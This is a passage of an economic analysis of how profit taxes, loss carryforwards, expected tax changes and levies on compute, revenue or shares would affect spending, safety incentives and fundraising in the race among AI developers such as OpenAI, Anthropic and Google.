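x/(x + y) × [(1 − t)V + tdx] − x

Alder stops spending when another dollar brings back only a dollar, and so does Birch. With N equal developers, this happens when each spends

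V(N − 1)/N² × (1 − t)/(1 − dt(2N − 1)/N²)

With two developers and no loss of value from waiting (d = 1), each developer spends $20 at a 50 percent tax rate and $23.40 at 21 percent. The tax reduces spending, but much less than it would if nobody could deduct anything.

The winner's deduction is worth more than Alder's 50 percent chance of winning suggests. If Alder spends another dollar, it has a 50 percent chance of deducting that dollar, which adds 50 cents of deductions on average. The extra dollar also makes Alder slightly more likely to win and deduct everything else it has spent, which adds another 25 cents on average. At a 50 percent tax rate, these 75 cents of expected deductions are worth 37.5 cents. So although the tax takes half the prize, it also offsets more than a third of the cost of a small increase in spending.

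*Tullock's contest with reimbursements* (Matros and Armanios, 2009) shows that total spending, net of reimbursements, is highest when the winner gets its costs back and lowest when the losers do. Alder's contest fits this result, since each developer would spend about $14 instead of $20 if only the loser could get tax relief. Tax relief for only the winner therefore encourages more racing than tax relief for only the loser.

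Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, study taxes on profits and on spending in contests such as lobbying for a government favor, and identify conditions under which a tax raises revenue without reducing the firms' effort or profits. In Alder's contest, a 50 percent tax with no relief collects $50, but the two developers' combined expected gain falls by only $25, because they also spend $25 less on racing. Unlike lobbying, which usually just decides who gets an existing benefit, spending on AI also creates something new.

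### More rivals, slower relief and a second survivor

In the earlier example of $100 billion in old losses, a dollar of later tax relief was worth 58 cents today. The table shows how each developer's spending changes if relief is that slow, or if there are more developers. The last column gives the untaxed stake (the part of a developer's gain from winning that no profit tax reaches) at which the tax stops lowering spending.

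| Developers | Value today of $1 of relief | Change in spending at 21% tax | Change in spending at 50% tax | Untaxed stake at which the tax stops lowering spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.00 | −6% | −20% | 33% of the prize |
| 2 | $0.58 | −13% | −36% | 130% of the prize |
| 3 | $1.00 | −11% | −31% | 80% of the prize |
| 3 | $0.58 | −15% | −40% | 210% of the prize |
| 5 | $1.00 | −15% | −39% | 178% of the prize |
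| 5 | $0.58 | −17% | −44% | 379% of the prize |

These changes in spending assume that developers have no untaxed stake in the race. The tax reduces spending more when there are more developers, because each is less likely to ever use its deductions, and when relief is slow, because the deductions are worth less.

This assumes that the loser earns nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic could both end up profitable, with one much larger than the other. Suppose the winner earns $100 and the loser $40. Without a tax, each spends $15, since they are competing only for the extra $60. Both will have enough profit to deduct their costs, so if the delay in getting tax relief doesn't reduce its value, a tax at any rate below 100 percent leaves spending at $15. If the delay reduces the value of relief to 58 cents on the dollar, a 50 percent tax cuts each developer's spending to $10.60. The tax therefore affects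 spending most if developers expect a single winner.

### A race against a company with other profits

The single-developer example showed that a higher tax could discourage OpenAI without changing Google's plans, but it did not show how the tax would affect the race as a whole.

Suppose Birch gets immediate tax relief on its costs, as Google does, while Alder can deduct its costs only if it wins. At a tax rate of 50 percent, and if Alder's relief loses no value by coming later, Birch spends $24.50 and Alder spends $18.50. Their combined spending falls from $50 to $43, almost entirely because Alder cuts back, and Birch's chance of winning rises from 50 to 57 percent. If Alder's later relief is worth 58 cents on the dollar, combined spending falls to about $38 and Birch's chance rises to 62 percent.

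The race slows down in this example, but the tax also helps the company that already has other profits. Birch spends slightly less than before because Alder is now a weaker rival. A government worried about the concentration of power in AI might not like that tradeoff.

### An untaxed stake can reverse the result

A developer's untaxed stake, W, may include its mission, influence over how the technology develops, or keeping a rival from winning. The table shows how much each of two equal developers spends at a 50 percent tax rate, with a prize of $100 and d = 1.

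| Untaxed stake | No tax | Immediate relief for both | Relief only for the winner | No relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $20.00 | $12.50 |
| $20 | $30.00 | $35.00 | $28.00 | $17.50 |
| $33.33 | $33.33 | $41.67 | $33.33 | $20.83 |
| $100 | $50.00 | $75.00 | $60.00 | $37.50 |

If only the winner can deduct its costs, the tax lowers spending when the untaxed stake is less than a third of the prize and raises spending when it is more than a third. With a stake of $100, the tax raises each developer's spending from $50 to $60.

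This happens because the government taxes the winner's profit but not its influence, yet lets the winner deduct what it spent pursuing both. Suppose Alder would pay a lot just to keep Birch from winning. The government doesn't tax that benefit, but if Alder wins, the government pays half the cost of obtaining it, so the tax works partly as a subsidy for keeping Birch from winning.

An extra dollar of spending brings 75 cents of expected deductions, so the tax lowers spending only if taxable profit makes up more than 75 percent of what the winner gains. That is the same as saying that the untaxed stake is less than a third of the prize. In general, the tax lowers spending if

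W/V < N²/(d(2N − 1)) − 1

The tax rate doesn't appear in this condition. A higher rate makes the effect larger but doesn't change its direction. With more rivals or slower relief, the deduction is worth less, so the untaxed stake has to be larger before the tax increases spending. With three developers and relief worth 58 cents, the stake would have to be more than twice the prize.

Immediate relief makes the problem worse because, if both developers get it, the tax raises spending whenever there is any untaxed stake. This gives a government that wants to slow the race a further reason not to offer a refund on Norway's model. The same effect applies to Google and Meta, which can already deduct most of their costs without a refund. With no relief, the tax always reduces spending, though it takes less of the total gain when the untaxed stake is large.

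The subsidy has a limit because the winner can't deduct more than it earns. Suppose two developers compete for a taxable prize of $100 and an untaxed stake of $200. Each spends $75 without a tax and $100, the whole taxable prize, with a 50 percent tax. If the untaxed stake is above $300, each spends more than $100 even without a tax. The winner then has no taxable income, so the tax raises no revenue and changes no decisions.

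### When investors insist on breaking even

Alder's managers may want influence, but investors supply most of the money. Buyers of new shares get no influence from an Alder victory, and they may refuse to fund spending that loses money on average. The tax can then strongly affect spending, even if the managers care only about winning.

To see this, suppose Alder's managers want the best possible chance of winning and will spend as much as they can without an expected loss. Building the technology is hard, so even a developer with no rival might fail. If Alder spends x, its chance of success is

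80% × x/(20 + x)

Alder breaks even when it spends $60 on a race for a $100 prize, because that spending gives it a 60 percent chance of success. Under a 50 percent tax, its break-even spending falls to $20 with no relief and to about $33 if it can deduct its costs only after success, but stays at $60 with immediate relief. With no relief, Alder wouldn't enter the race at a tax rate of 75 percent or more.

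In this version, a rival with worse technology or higher costs stays out because Alder has already spent so much that the rival would lose money by joining. That is hard to reconcile with an industry in which several developers keep investing. But investors limit what a loss-making developer can spend, so a tax that makes them less willing to fund it affects mission-driven managers as well as greedy ones.

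Whether an untaxed stake turns the tax into a subsidy depends partly on whose motives determine the budget. A developer with plenty of cash and firm founder control can follow its managers' wishes for a while, but one that has to raise money every few months must give more weight to what its investors want.

### Less spending is not the same as more safety

A developer could respond to a profit tax by buying fewer chips or by cutting its safety team. The contest between Alder and Birch includes no safety decisions, so it can't show which would happen.

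Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of the choice between speed and safety. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Choosing more safety therefore lowers both a team's chance of winning and its chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

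The risk of disaster depends heavily on enmity, which measures how bad it is for a team when a rival succeeds. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and the maximum capability is 1, the risk at an enmity of 1 is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. At an enmity of 0.5, it falls to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five. More information can increase the risk. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capability, it rises from 50 to 67 percent.

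These figures illustrate the incentives and don't forecast the danger from real AI systems. The model has no spending, tax or deductible losses. One way to add a tax is to assume it cuts every team's budget and reduces all their capabilities in the same proportion. If the maximum capability falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information rises from 50 to 75 percent. The gaps in capability between teams shrink, so skimping on safety has a larger effect on who wins. Under this assumption, the tax would reduce spending and make a disaster more likely.

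A profit tax could also make winning less attractive compared with losing, which would tend to increase safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies this effect by adding a pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The effect on safety depends on how much the firms value the causes that receive the money. If τ is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, e the enmity and g a measure of how much the firms dislike those causes, from 0 (as good as winning the money themselves) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), the enmity that matters for the firms' safety choices becomes

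e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τg)

Suppose two firms know each other's capability, their capability gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. Without a pledge, the winner's safety level is 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If the winner has pledged half its prize to causes that both firms value as much as their own profit, the risk falls to 20 percent. If they dislike the causes somewhat (g = 0.4), it falls to 36 percent. If they consider the causes as bad as a disaster, it stays at 60 percent.

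Sharing the revenue from a profit tax widely through a fund might likewise make a rival's victory easier to accept. The 60 percent case is extreme, since few people would consider ordinary government spending as bad as a disaster that could kill everyone.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* assumes that the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it. In its main example, with two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, both would gain from pledging the whole prize as long as g is at most about 0.4. Firms become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, because they gain more from the extra safety. A tax applies without their consent, but an American tax may not reach a Chinese competitor, which would then keep its whole prize.

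Like Armstrong and colleagues' model, the pledge model leaves out costs and losses, so it can't show whether a late deduction would weaken or strengthen a tax's effect. It also treats the winner's capability as given, although a developer decides how much to spend on chips and staff at the same time as it decides how carefully to test its AI models.

Gan's model of the takeoff period gives another reason to think that a tax might slow the pace. If a tax took half of the commercial prize and nothing else changed, the prize would fall from half of what the labs stand to gain to a third. With three labs, each would then need a cut in danger of about 5.8 points, rather than 8.3, to accept another month of delay. The effect would be smaller if the other gains also went mainly to whoever arrived first.

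A government could link a profit tax to safety more directly by charging a lower rate to developers whose models meet safety standards. That would give them a reason to spend on safety as well as to race less. But regulators would need a reliable way to measure safety, and developers might learn to pass the tests without making their models safer.

### What developers say about their motives

The size of the untaxed stake matters a lot, but nobody has measured it. The best available evidence is what developers say and do about slowing down, including their many statements on the subject in 2026.

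Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic can do more to improve other companies' safety practices if it leads, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. This influence over rivals is an untaxed stake, because a profit tax would take only some of Anthropic's earnings. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead to follow its mission.

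Only some motives besides profit are part of this stake. In the first essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. That is a reason to want AI soon, but it's a reason to want Anthropic to win only if its rivals would develop those cures later or less well. He also wants to keep authoritarian governments from building powerful AI first. This could make Anthropic race harder against Chinese developers, but it gives Anthropic little reason to race against OpenAI.

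Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than essays. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as intended (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

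These steps suggest that Anthropic cares about more than next quarter's profit, but we can't infer from them how much it would spend to win. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time. A company interested only in long-term profit might also wait six weeks to avoid the theft of a very expensive model. And a developer whose main concern is safety may be less eager to win if winning requires taking risks, so a non-commercial motive doesn't always lead to more racing.

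OpenAI's statements are harder to interpret. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects a shift toward safety to have a cost, but thinks the shift is worth it to maintain confidence that American companies develop AI responsibly. Public confidence is also good for business. In late November he called for limits on how much smarter than people AI systems can become. But OpenAI still wants to build smarter AI, and a company can support limits that apply to everyone while still not wanting to fall behind its competitors.

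The timing is another reason for caution. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion when Amodei first called for a slower pace. A leader may lose little from a slowdown that also applies to its rivals, and Amodei presents coordination as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers saw the essay as marketing for the share sale, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. The marketing explanation fits the second essay less well, since Amodei published it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

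Other developers also gave limited support. Altman agreed with pacing and promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI's systems, while Musk replied only that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says that neither fully endorsed Amodei's plan and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

The blogger thezvi criticizes Amodei's account of his own company in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic has a mixed record of making sacrifices for its mission, and that its pursuit of influence leads other companies to race as well. If so, one developer's untaxed stake in winning can increase another's, because OpenAI may want to win partly to prevent Anthropic from setting the rules.

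Suppose the prize in the contest is worth $1 trillion today and relief is worth 58 cents on the dollar. A profit tax would then increase spending by two equal developers only if each valued the other, untaxed benefits of winning at more than $1.3 trillion. With three developers, the threshold is $2.1 trillion. Some founders may value control over a technology like this that highly, but their investors probably don't, so the tax is more likely to reduce than increase spending by an independent developer that depends on new investors. An increase is more plausible for Google because it gets relief immediately, so even small untaxed benefits can be enough.

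## How expected taxes affect valuations and fundraising

If investors expect a higher tax on OpenAI's profits in the 2030s, its shares are worth less to them now, as in the example of Alder's announced tax increase. Economists call this fall in value tax capitalization. It is the best argument against the incentive reading, because developers sell shares to pay for much of their spending in the loss-making phase.

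### What a later tax takes off today's value

If all of a developer's value comes from taxed profit, its shares are together worth

V = Σ (1 − t)Πₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

where Πₙ is the taxable profit that investors expect in year n, t the tax rate, r the yearly return they want, and Σ means adding up all the years. The factor 1 − t applies to every year's profit, so raising the rate from t₀ to t₁ lowers the whole value by

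(t₁ − t₀)/(1 − t₀)

For an increase from 21 to 35 percent, this is 0.14/0.79, or about 17.7 percent.

A tax increase lowers a company's value by the same percentage however late the profit arrives. At a 10 percent discount rate, a company that will earn $100 billion a year forever, starting next year, is worth $790 billion with a 21 percent tax and $650 billion with a 35 percent tax, a fall of 17.7 percent. If the profit starts in year 6 instead, the company pays no tax for the first five years, but the increase still lowers its value by 17.7 percent, from $490 billion to $404 billion.

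Investors may doubt that the tax will ever take effect, or expect it to miss some of the profit. The fall in the company's value is then 17.7 percent multiplied by the probability of the tax and by the share of that value that comes from taxed profit. In this example, a surtax on only the first ten years of profit would reach about 61 percent of the value. If investors gave it a 30 percent chance of taking effect, the company's value would fall by 3.3 percent.

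The fall in value can also be larger than 17.7 percent for a developer that is still making losses, because its owners bear most of the losses at either tax rate but keep less of the later profit at the higher one. If its future profits are worth $200 billion today before tax, its future losses amount to $40 billion in today's money, and each dollar of tax relief on those losses is worth 58 cents, as in the carryforward example, the company is worth about $123 billion at a 21 percent rate and $98 billion at 35 percent, a fall of 20 percent.

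### How share prices responded to the 2017 tax cut

Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on cutting the federal corporate tax rate from 35 to 15 percent, and his victory surprised investors. Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler (2018), in *Company Stock Price Reactions to the 2016 Election Shock*, found that shares in companies with high tax rates then outperformed the rest of the market. Companies with large tax assets from loss carryforwards underperformed, as one would expect, since past losses save less tax when the rate is lower. Congress didn't start work on a tax bill during Trump's first hundred days, so investors were responding to a law they only expected.

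Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler (2018), in *Unequal Rewards to Firms*, studied share prices as the tax cut went through Congress at the end of 2017. For about 1,460 companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, they measured how far each company's share price moved beyond what the overall market's movement would predict. They then compared this with the cash tax each company had recently paid as a percentage of its profit, controlling for size, growth, profitability and industry.

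A company whose tax rate was 10 points higher gained about 0.4 percentage points more between the release of the House bill on November 2 and Trump's signature on December 22. About half of this difference came on the first trading day after the Senate vote. The result for the whole period is only just statistically significant, but the results for that day and for November 2 are clearer.

Under the formula, a cut from 35 to 21 percent should raise the value of fully taxed profit by 0.14/0.65, or 21.5 percent. Yet on these estimates, a company that paid 35 percent gained only about 1.4 points more than one that paid nothing. Part of the reason is that investors had expected some kind of tax cut for a year, so some of the response came before the seven weeks studied. One year's tax payment is also a poor guide to what a company will pay in the long run. The study is good evidence that expected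 taxes move share prices, but it doesn't show whether the effect is as large as the formula predicts.

Wagner and colleagues also found that, over 287 trading days, the market as a whole tended to rise when high-tax companies did better than low-tax ones. On days when share prices were one standard deviation more sensitive to taxes, the market's return was 0.15 percentage points higher. They say this can't prove the tax cut caused the rise, because other news could have moved both the market and the gap between high-tax and low-tax companies.

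Unlike AI developers, the companies in this sample were all profitable, because the economists could calculate a tax rate only for companies with a profit. The 2016 result on carryforwards is closer to OpenAI's situation, though a company with a large carryforward may already be profitable.

Investors may also be slow to work out complicated tax effects. In later research on the same law, Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler found that the measures other researchers had used captured only half of the law's effect on companies. Share prices reflected the full effect only in the following year, once companies had published their results. OpenAI's investors face a harder calculation, because its tax bills are years away and depend on deductions that outsiders can't see.

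### Share prices and AI taxes in 2026

The clearest market response to an AI tax proposal came in South Korea in May 2026, after Kim Yong-beom, the government's policy chief, suggested paying a "citizen dividend" out of taxes on AI profits. NDTV's *What Caused Samsung, Nvidia, And AMD Shares To Drop Sharply* reports that the country's main share index fell by more than 5 percent and that the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix lost about 4 percent each. After officials explained that Kim meant only the extra revenue that existing taxes were already bringing in, the index partly recovered and closed down about 2.3 percent.

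The recovery is better evidence than the fall because it came just after a denial of the new tax. But this is one day in one market, and both chipmakers already earn large profits, so it is weak evidence about a developer that expects its first tax bill years later.

American politicians have proposed harsher measures without an obvious effect on Anthropic's value. On June 1, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund that would receive half the share capital of large AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centers, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A 10 percent chance of losing half the company would by itself take 5 percent off the value of its shares. But Anthropic's valuation in November was above the $965 billion of its May funding round. Investors may have thought Sanders's plan very unlikely, or good news about sales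 may have outweighed it.

In a much bigger fall in AI shares, the Nasdaq-100, an index of large technology companies, lost 6.4 percent on November 5, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Stocks Just Crashed by $2.3 Trillion* (2026). KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) and CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* attribute the fall to fears of regulation and limits on data centers, along with doubts that AI spending will pay off. Neither mentions taxes, so the fall is not evidence about their effect.

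Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, so investors had notice that such taxes were possible. However, the prospectus has more than 90 pages of risks, and the mention doesn't show that anyone paid less for the shares because of it.

### What a lower valuation does to fundraising

Even if investors cut a developer's valuation by the full 17.7 percent, its spending might hardly change. Suppose OpenAI raises the full $20 billion of its latest round at $1.25 trillion, which The Paypers (2026) describes as its target valuation before the new money. The new investors would own 1.57 percent of a company worth $1.27 trillion. If the valuation before the new money were 17.7 percent lower, they would own 1.91 percent, so dilution, the share of ownership that existing holders give up, would rise by a third of a percentage point.

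| Company and sum raised | Value before the new money | Dilution with no tax change | Dilution after a 3.3% fall | Dilution after a 17.7% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $20 billion | $1,250 billion | 1.57% | 1.63% | 1.91% |
| Anthropic's listing, $105 billion | $995 billion | 9.6% | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Invented smaller developer, $50 billion | $100 billion | 33.3% | 34.1% | 37.8% |

The Anthropic row includes the private placement but not the shares the co-founders sold. Dilution rises by 1.8 points because Anthropic raised far more relative to its value than OpenAI did.

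OpenAI could instead refuse to sell more than a 1.57 percent stake. It would then raise about $16.5 billion, which is $3.5 billion less, or about four weeks of the cash it expects to burn in 2026.

The extra dilution also overstates what raising money costs existing shareholders. They give up shares worth $20 billion with or without the tax, and OpenAI has to issue more shares to raise that amount only because each one is worth less. Existing shareholders lose about $220 billion as soon as investors expect the tax, whether or not OpenAI raises more money. Because that loss doesn't depend on fundraising, the choice to raise $20 billion still depends mainly on whether the spending will return more than $20 billion after tax.

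Raising money does become more expensive if managers and investors disagree about the tax. Suppose OpenAI's managers are sure that Congress will repeal it, but investors price it in full. To raise $20 billion, the managers would have to sell 1.91 percent of a company they consider worth $1.27 trillion. They would think they were giving up $24.2 billion to get $20 billion, and might prefer to wait.

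Dilution can also matter to founders because selling shares often means losing votes. This is a minor concern at Anthropic, where Mowshowitz expects the founders' special share to let them largely run the company indefinitely.

Anthropic's listing gives some idea of how a developer behaves when its valuation drops. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought the company could be worth up to $2 trillion. By mid-November they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers. That drop was about twice as large as the one a tax increase to 35 percent would cause, yet Anthropic still carried out the largest share sale on record. On the first day of trading, the share price fell 15.5 percent from its high to the close, almost as much as the tax increase would lower the valuation.

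Other uncertainties about Anthropic's value are even larger. PitchBook calculates that the $965 billion valuation from May requires a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40 to 50 percent. If the margin were below 35 percent, the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less. An investor who is unsure about the margin may give little thought to the tax rate in 2032.

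Anthropic isn't typical, though, because it had more than $130 billion in hand and could have postponed the sale. A developer that needs money to pay next year's bills has fewer choices.

### When a lower valuation would cut spending

A tax can stop a project altogether if investors are already close to the most they will pay. Suppose a developer needs $50 billion to finish a model and will be worth $60 billion afterwards at a 21 percent tax rate. Investors will fund it in return for five-sixths of the shares. At 35 percent the finished company is worth 17.7 percent less, or about $49 billion, so even owning all of it wouldn't repay them, and the developer can't raise the money. A drop of the same size took a third of a percentage point of ownership from OpenAI.

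The companies nearest this limit may be the suppliers that build data centers and rent out chips, such as CoreWeave. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller AI firms to raise money before the November fall. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default then reached a record. If a tax on AI profits also covered these suppliers, some might build less, leaving developers fewer chips to rent.

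A lower valuation can also affect the race by making it harder to hire and keep staff. If a developer's shares fell by the full 17.7 percent, it would have to give an engineer 21.5 percent more of them to provide $1 million in stock. Its employees' unvested shares would lose value too, so rivals could hire those employees away more easily. Google would be well placed to do this if the tax applied only to profits from AI, because most of its value comes from other businesses and its shares would fall less. A tax that affected every employer equally wouldn't give Google this advantage.

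Borrowing is riskier for a developer than selling shares, because a borrower has to repay a fixed amount whatever the tax rate. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of taxable income a year and must repay $7.5 billion of loan principal each year. It can deduct interest, within limits, but not principal. At a 21 percent tax rate it keeps $7.9 billion, which covers the repayment, but at 35 percent it keeps $6.5 billion, which doesn't. Lenders who expected the higher tax would lend less. A higher rate also makes the interest deduction more valuable, so a profitable developer may want to borrow more just as lenders become more careful.

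Anthropic has used little debt so far, apart from notes that convert into shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Amodei told CNBC the company hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating and would like to use debt at some point. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that much of its infrastructure cost is fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that slower growth could therefore leave the company short of cash and increase the risk of default under its financing agreements. A higher tax bill in a bad year would add to that risk, though a year bad enough to threaten default may not produce much taxable income.

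Google mostly escapes these problems. It pays for AI largely out of current profits, so a lower share price doesn't directly reduce its budget.

### Suppliers, index funds and other buyers

The formula assumes that people buy a developer's shares only for its after-tax profit, but some of Anthropic's largest investors can also gain from its spending. The buyers in its private placement, such as Nvidia and Microsoft, all make chips or sell computing. Khaleej Times also counts the chipmaker Micron among them. These companies may therefore accept a lower return on the shares.

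Suppose a chipmaker pays $100 for a developer's shares, which a tax increase has made worth $82 to other investors. The developer spends $60 of that on chips it wouldn't otherwise have bought from the chipmaker, and half the price is profit. The chipmaker earns $30 before tax, or $19.50 after tax at the new 35 percent rate. Including the $82 in shares, it comes out $1.50 ahead. If the developer would have bought the chips anyway, the chipmaker would lose money on the investment.

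Nobody outside these companies knows what return they would accept, and they may have bought Anthropic's shares just because they expected the price to rise. They also supplied only about a quarter of the $107.3 billion that investors paid for shares in the listing and the placement. But if new money from financial investors became scarce, suppliers with large orders at stake would have a reason to make up some of the shortfall. Doing so would weaken an expected tax's effect on the race.

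Index funds don't consider the tax, because they buy every company in an index in proportion to its size. Intropic, a research firm, estimates that by the end of 2026 these funds will buy up to 30 percent of the shares Anthropic offered. The price they pay still depends on what other investors think. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX suggested that some buyers didn't want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. Such buyers may largely ignore taxes while enthusiasm lasts, then react suddenly when it fades.

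### Taxes that a later Congress can change

Investors also have to guess whether a tax will still exist when a developer first has profit to tax. If Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2027 and OpenAI first had taxable income in 2031, two new Congresses would have been elected in between. Suppose each has a 25 percent chance of repealing the increase. The increase then has a 56 percent chance of surviving until 2031, and OpenAI's value falls by 10 percent instead of 17.7 percent. Google would start paying the higher rate immediately, so a later repeal would save it less. The chance of repeal therefore weakens the effect of a tax increase most for the developers furthest from making a profit.

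Congress could realistically repeal a tax on AI profits. It slowed the deduction for research spending from 2022, then reversed the change three years later. The tax would also have influential opponents. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 17.7 percent fall in its value would cost them about $27 billion. Thousands of employees also hold shares. Ordinary Americans own AI companies through their pensions and retirement accounts, as KJZZ points out, and some of them might dislike a tax that lowered the value of their savings.

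A later Congress could also make the tax harsher. Before a developer builds its data centers, the government has a reason to promise a moderate rate, since a higher one might discourage investment. Once the developer has spent the money, a higher tax can't undo the investment, so the government may be tempted to break its promise. Economists call this time inconsistency. The temptation would probably be strongest if one developer had clearly won the race and was earning enormous profits.

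The 2017 reform included a tax on profits that American companies had already earned abroad and could no longer reduce. The rate on the part held in cash and similar assets rose from 8.75 percent in House Republicans' original plan to 12 percent in the first House bill and 15.5 percent in the final law. From the House vote until the law passed, shares in companies with large foreign sales did worse than other shares, which Wagner and colleagues attribute to the rising tax.

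Investors have to combine the chance of repeal with the chance of a harsher tax. Suppose that after the government announces a 35 percent rate, they see a 40 percent chance that it goes back to 21 percent before the developer makes a profit, a 40 percent chance that it stays at 35, and a 20 percent chance that it rises to 50. The average of these rates, weighted by their probabilities, is 32.4 percent.

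Investors may also have expected a tax increase before the announcement. If they had given rates of 35 and 50 percent a 10 percent chance each, and otherwise expected the rate to stay at 21 percent, the average rate they expected was 25.3 percent. The announcement then lowers the developer's value by only 9.5 percent, because some of the fall happened earlier. This makes tax capitalization hard to measure, since a small change in share prices on announcement day can mean that investors doubt the tax or that they already expected it.

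## Levies that can be charged before there is profit

A government that wants money from OpenAI before the 2030s can change what counts as taxable income, or it can tax something a loss-making developer already has, such as computing, sales or shares. Either approach would slow the race only if it made an additional training run or compute contract more expensive, or left the winner with less.

### Changes to the profit tax

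Congress could again make developers spread domestic research deductions over five years, as it did from 2022 to 2024. OpenAI would have owed nothing for 2025 even under that rule, but Anthropic is close enough to break-even to be affected. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. If all of that had counted as domestic research, Anthropic could have deducted only a tenth of it in the first year. Its operating loss of about $0.7 billion would have become taxable income of about $4.6 billion, and the tax on that would have been just under $1 billion. Deductions for stock compensation and past losses would have reduced the bill, perhaps to very little.

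Slower deductions also make new research more expensive, but mainly for companies with taxable income. At a 10 percent discount rate, a dollar deducted on the five-year schedule is worth about as much as 80 cents deducted immediately, so a dollar of research would cost Google about 83 cents after tax instead of 79. A developer that expects no taxable income before 2031 loses almost nothing, because it would have to carry the deduction forward anyway. This reform would therefore raise research costs for Google, Meta and possibly Anthropic, but hardly at all for the developer with the largest losses.

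A tighter limit on loss carryforwards would hit OpenAI instead. Suppose old losses could offset only 50 percent of a year's income, down from 80 percent. The developer with $100 billion of old losses and $50 billion a year of later income would need four years to use those losses, and the tax saved would be worth $11.4 billion today instead of $12.1 billion. The penalty is small, and the government would still collect nothing until the developer had income. Anthropic has far smaller losses to carry forward. In a year with $20 billion of income, it would owe $2.1 billion instead of $1.5 billion, then recover the difference the next year if it stayed profitable.

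A surtax that ignores earlier losses would be much harsher. With the ordinary 21 percent tax, and relief worth 58 cents on the dollar, Alder and Birch would each spend about $21.70 in their contest for a $100 prize. Adding a 21-point surtax would lower this to about $17.70 if the winner could deduct its race costs under the surtax too, and to about $16 if it couldn't. The stricter version also can't raise spending when developers mainly want influence, because it reduces the prize without offsetting any of the cost.

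But even this surtax collects nothing in the loss-making phase, and its bar on deducting earlier losses would have little effect on Google, which has few of them. To treat the companies alike, Congress would have to tax Google's AI profit separately from its advertising profit, which would be difficult because both businesses use the same data centers and engineers.

### What other levies would collect

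The table shows what four levies would raise if nobody changed their behavior. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The profit tax column assumes that taxable income equals the operating result, so both companies have losses and owe nothing. The last column gives the taxable income that would produce the same amount in profit tax at the 21 percent rate.

| Levy | Amount | Profit tax for the same year | Taxable income that would yield as much |
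|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending ($7.33 billion) | 0.73 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue ($13.07 billion) | 0.39 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 2.5% of OpenAI's value in November 2026 ($1.25 trillion) | 31.3, in shares | 0 | 149 |
| 50% of the same value, once | 625, in shares | 0 | 2,976 |

The share levies are much larger on paper, but they would give the government a stake in a company that is still losing money, not revenue it can spend. Paying the $31.3 billion in cash would take more than three-quarters of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue. The revenue levy would have added only about 2 percent to OpenAI's 2025 operating loss.

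### Computing and data centers

A compute tax acts most directly on racing. If Alder and Birch both paid a 10 percent tax on their spending in the contest, each would still pay out $25, but $2.27 would go to the government, so each would buy 9 percent less computing. This holds whether or not they have taxable income, and whether they want profit or influence, since the tax makes competing for either more expensive.

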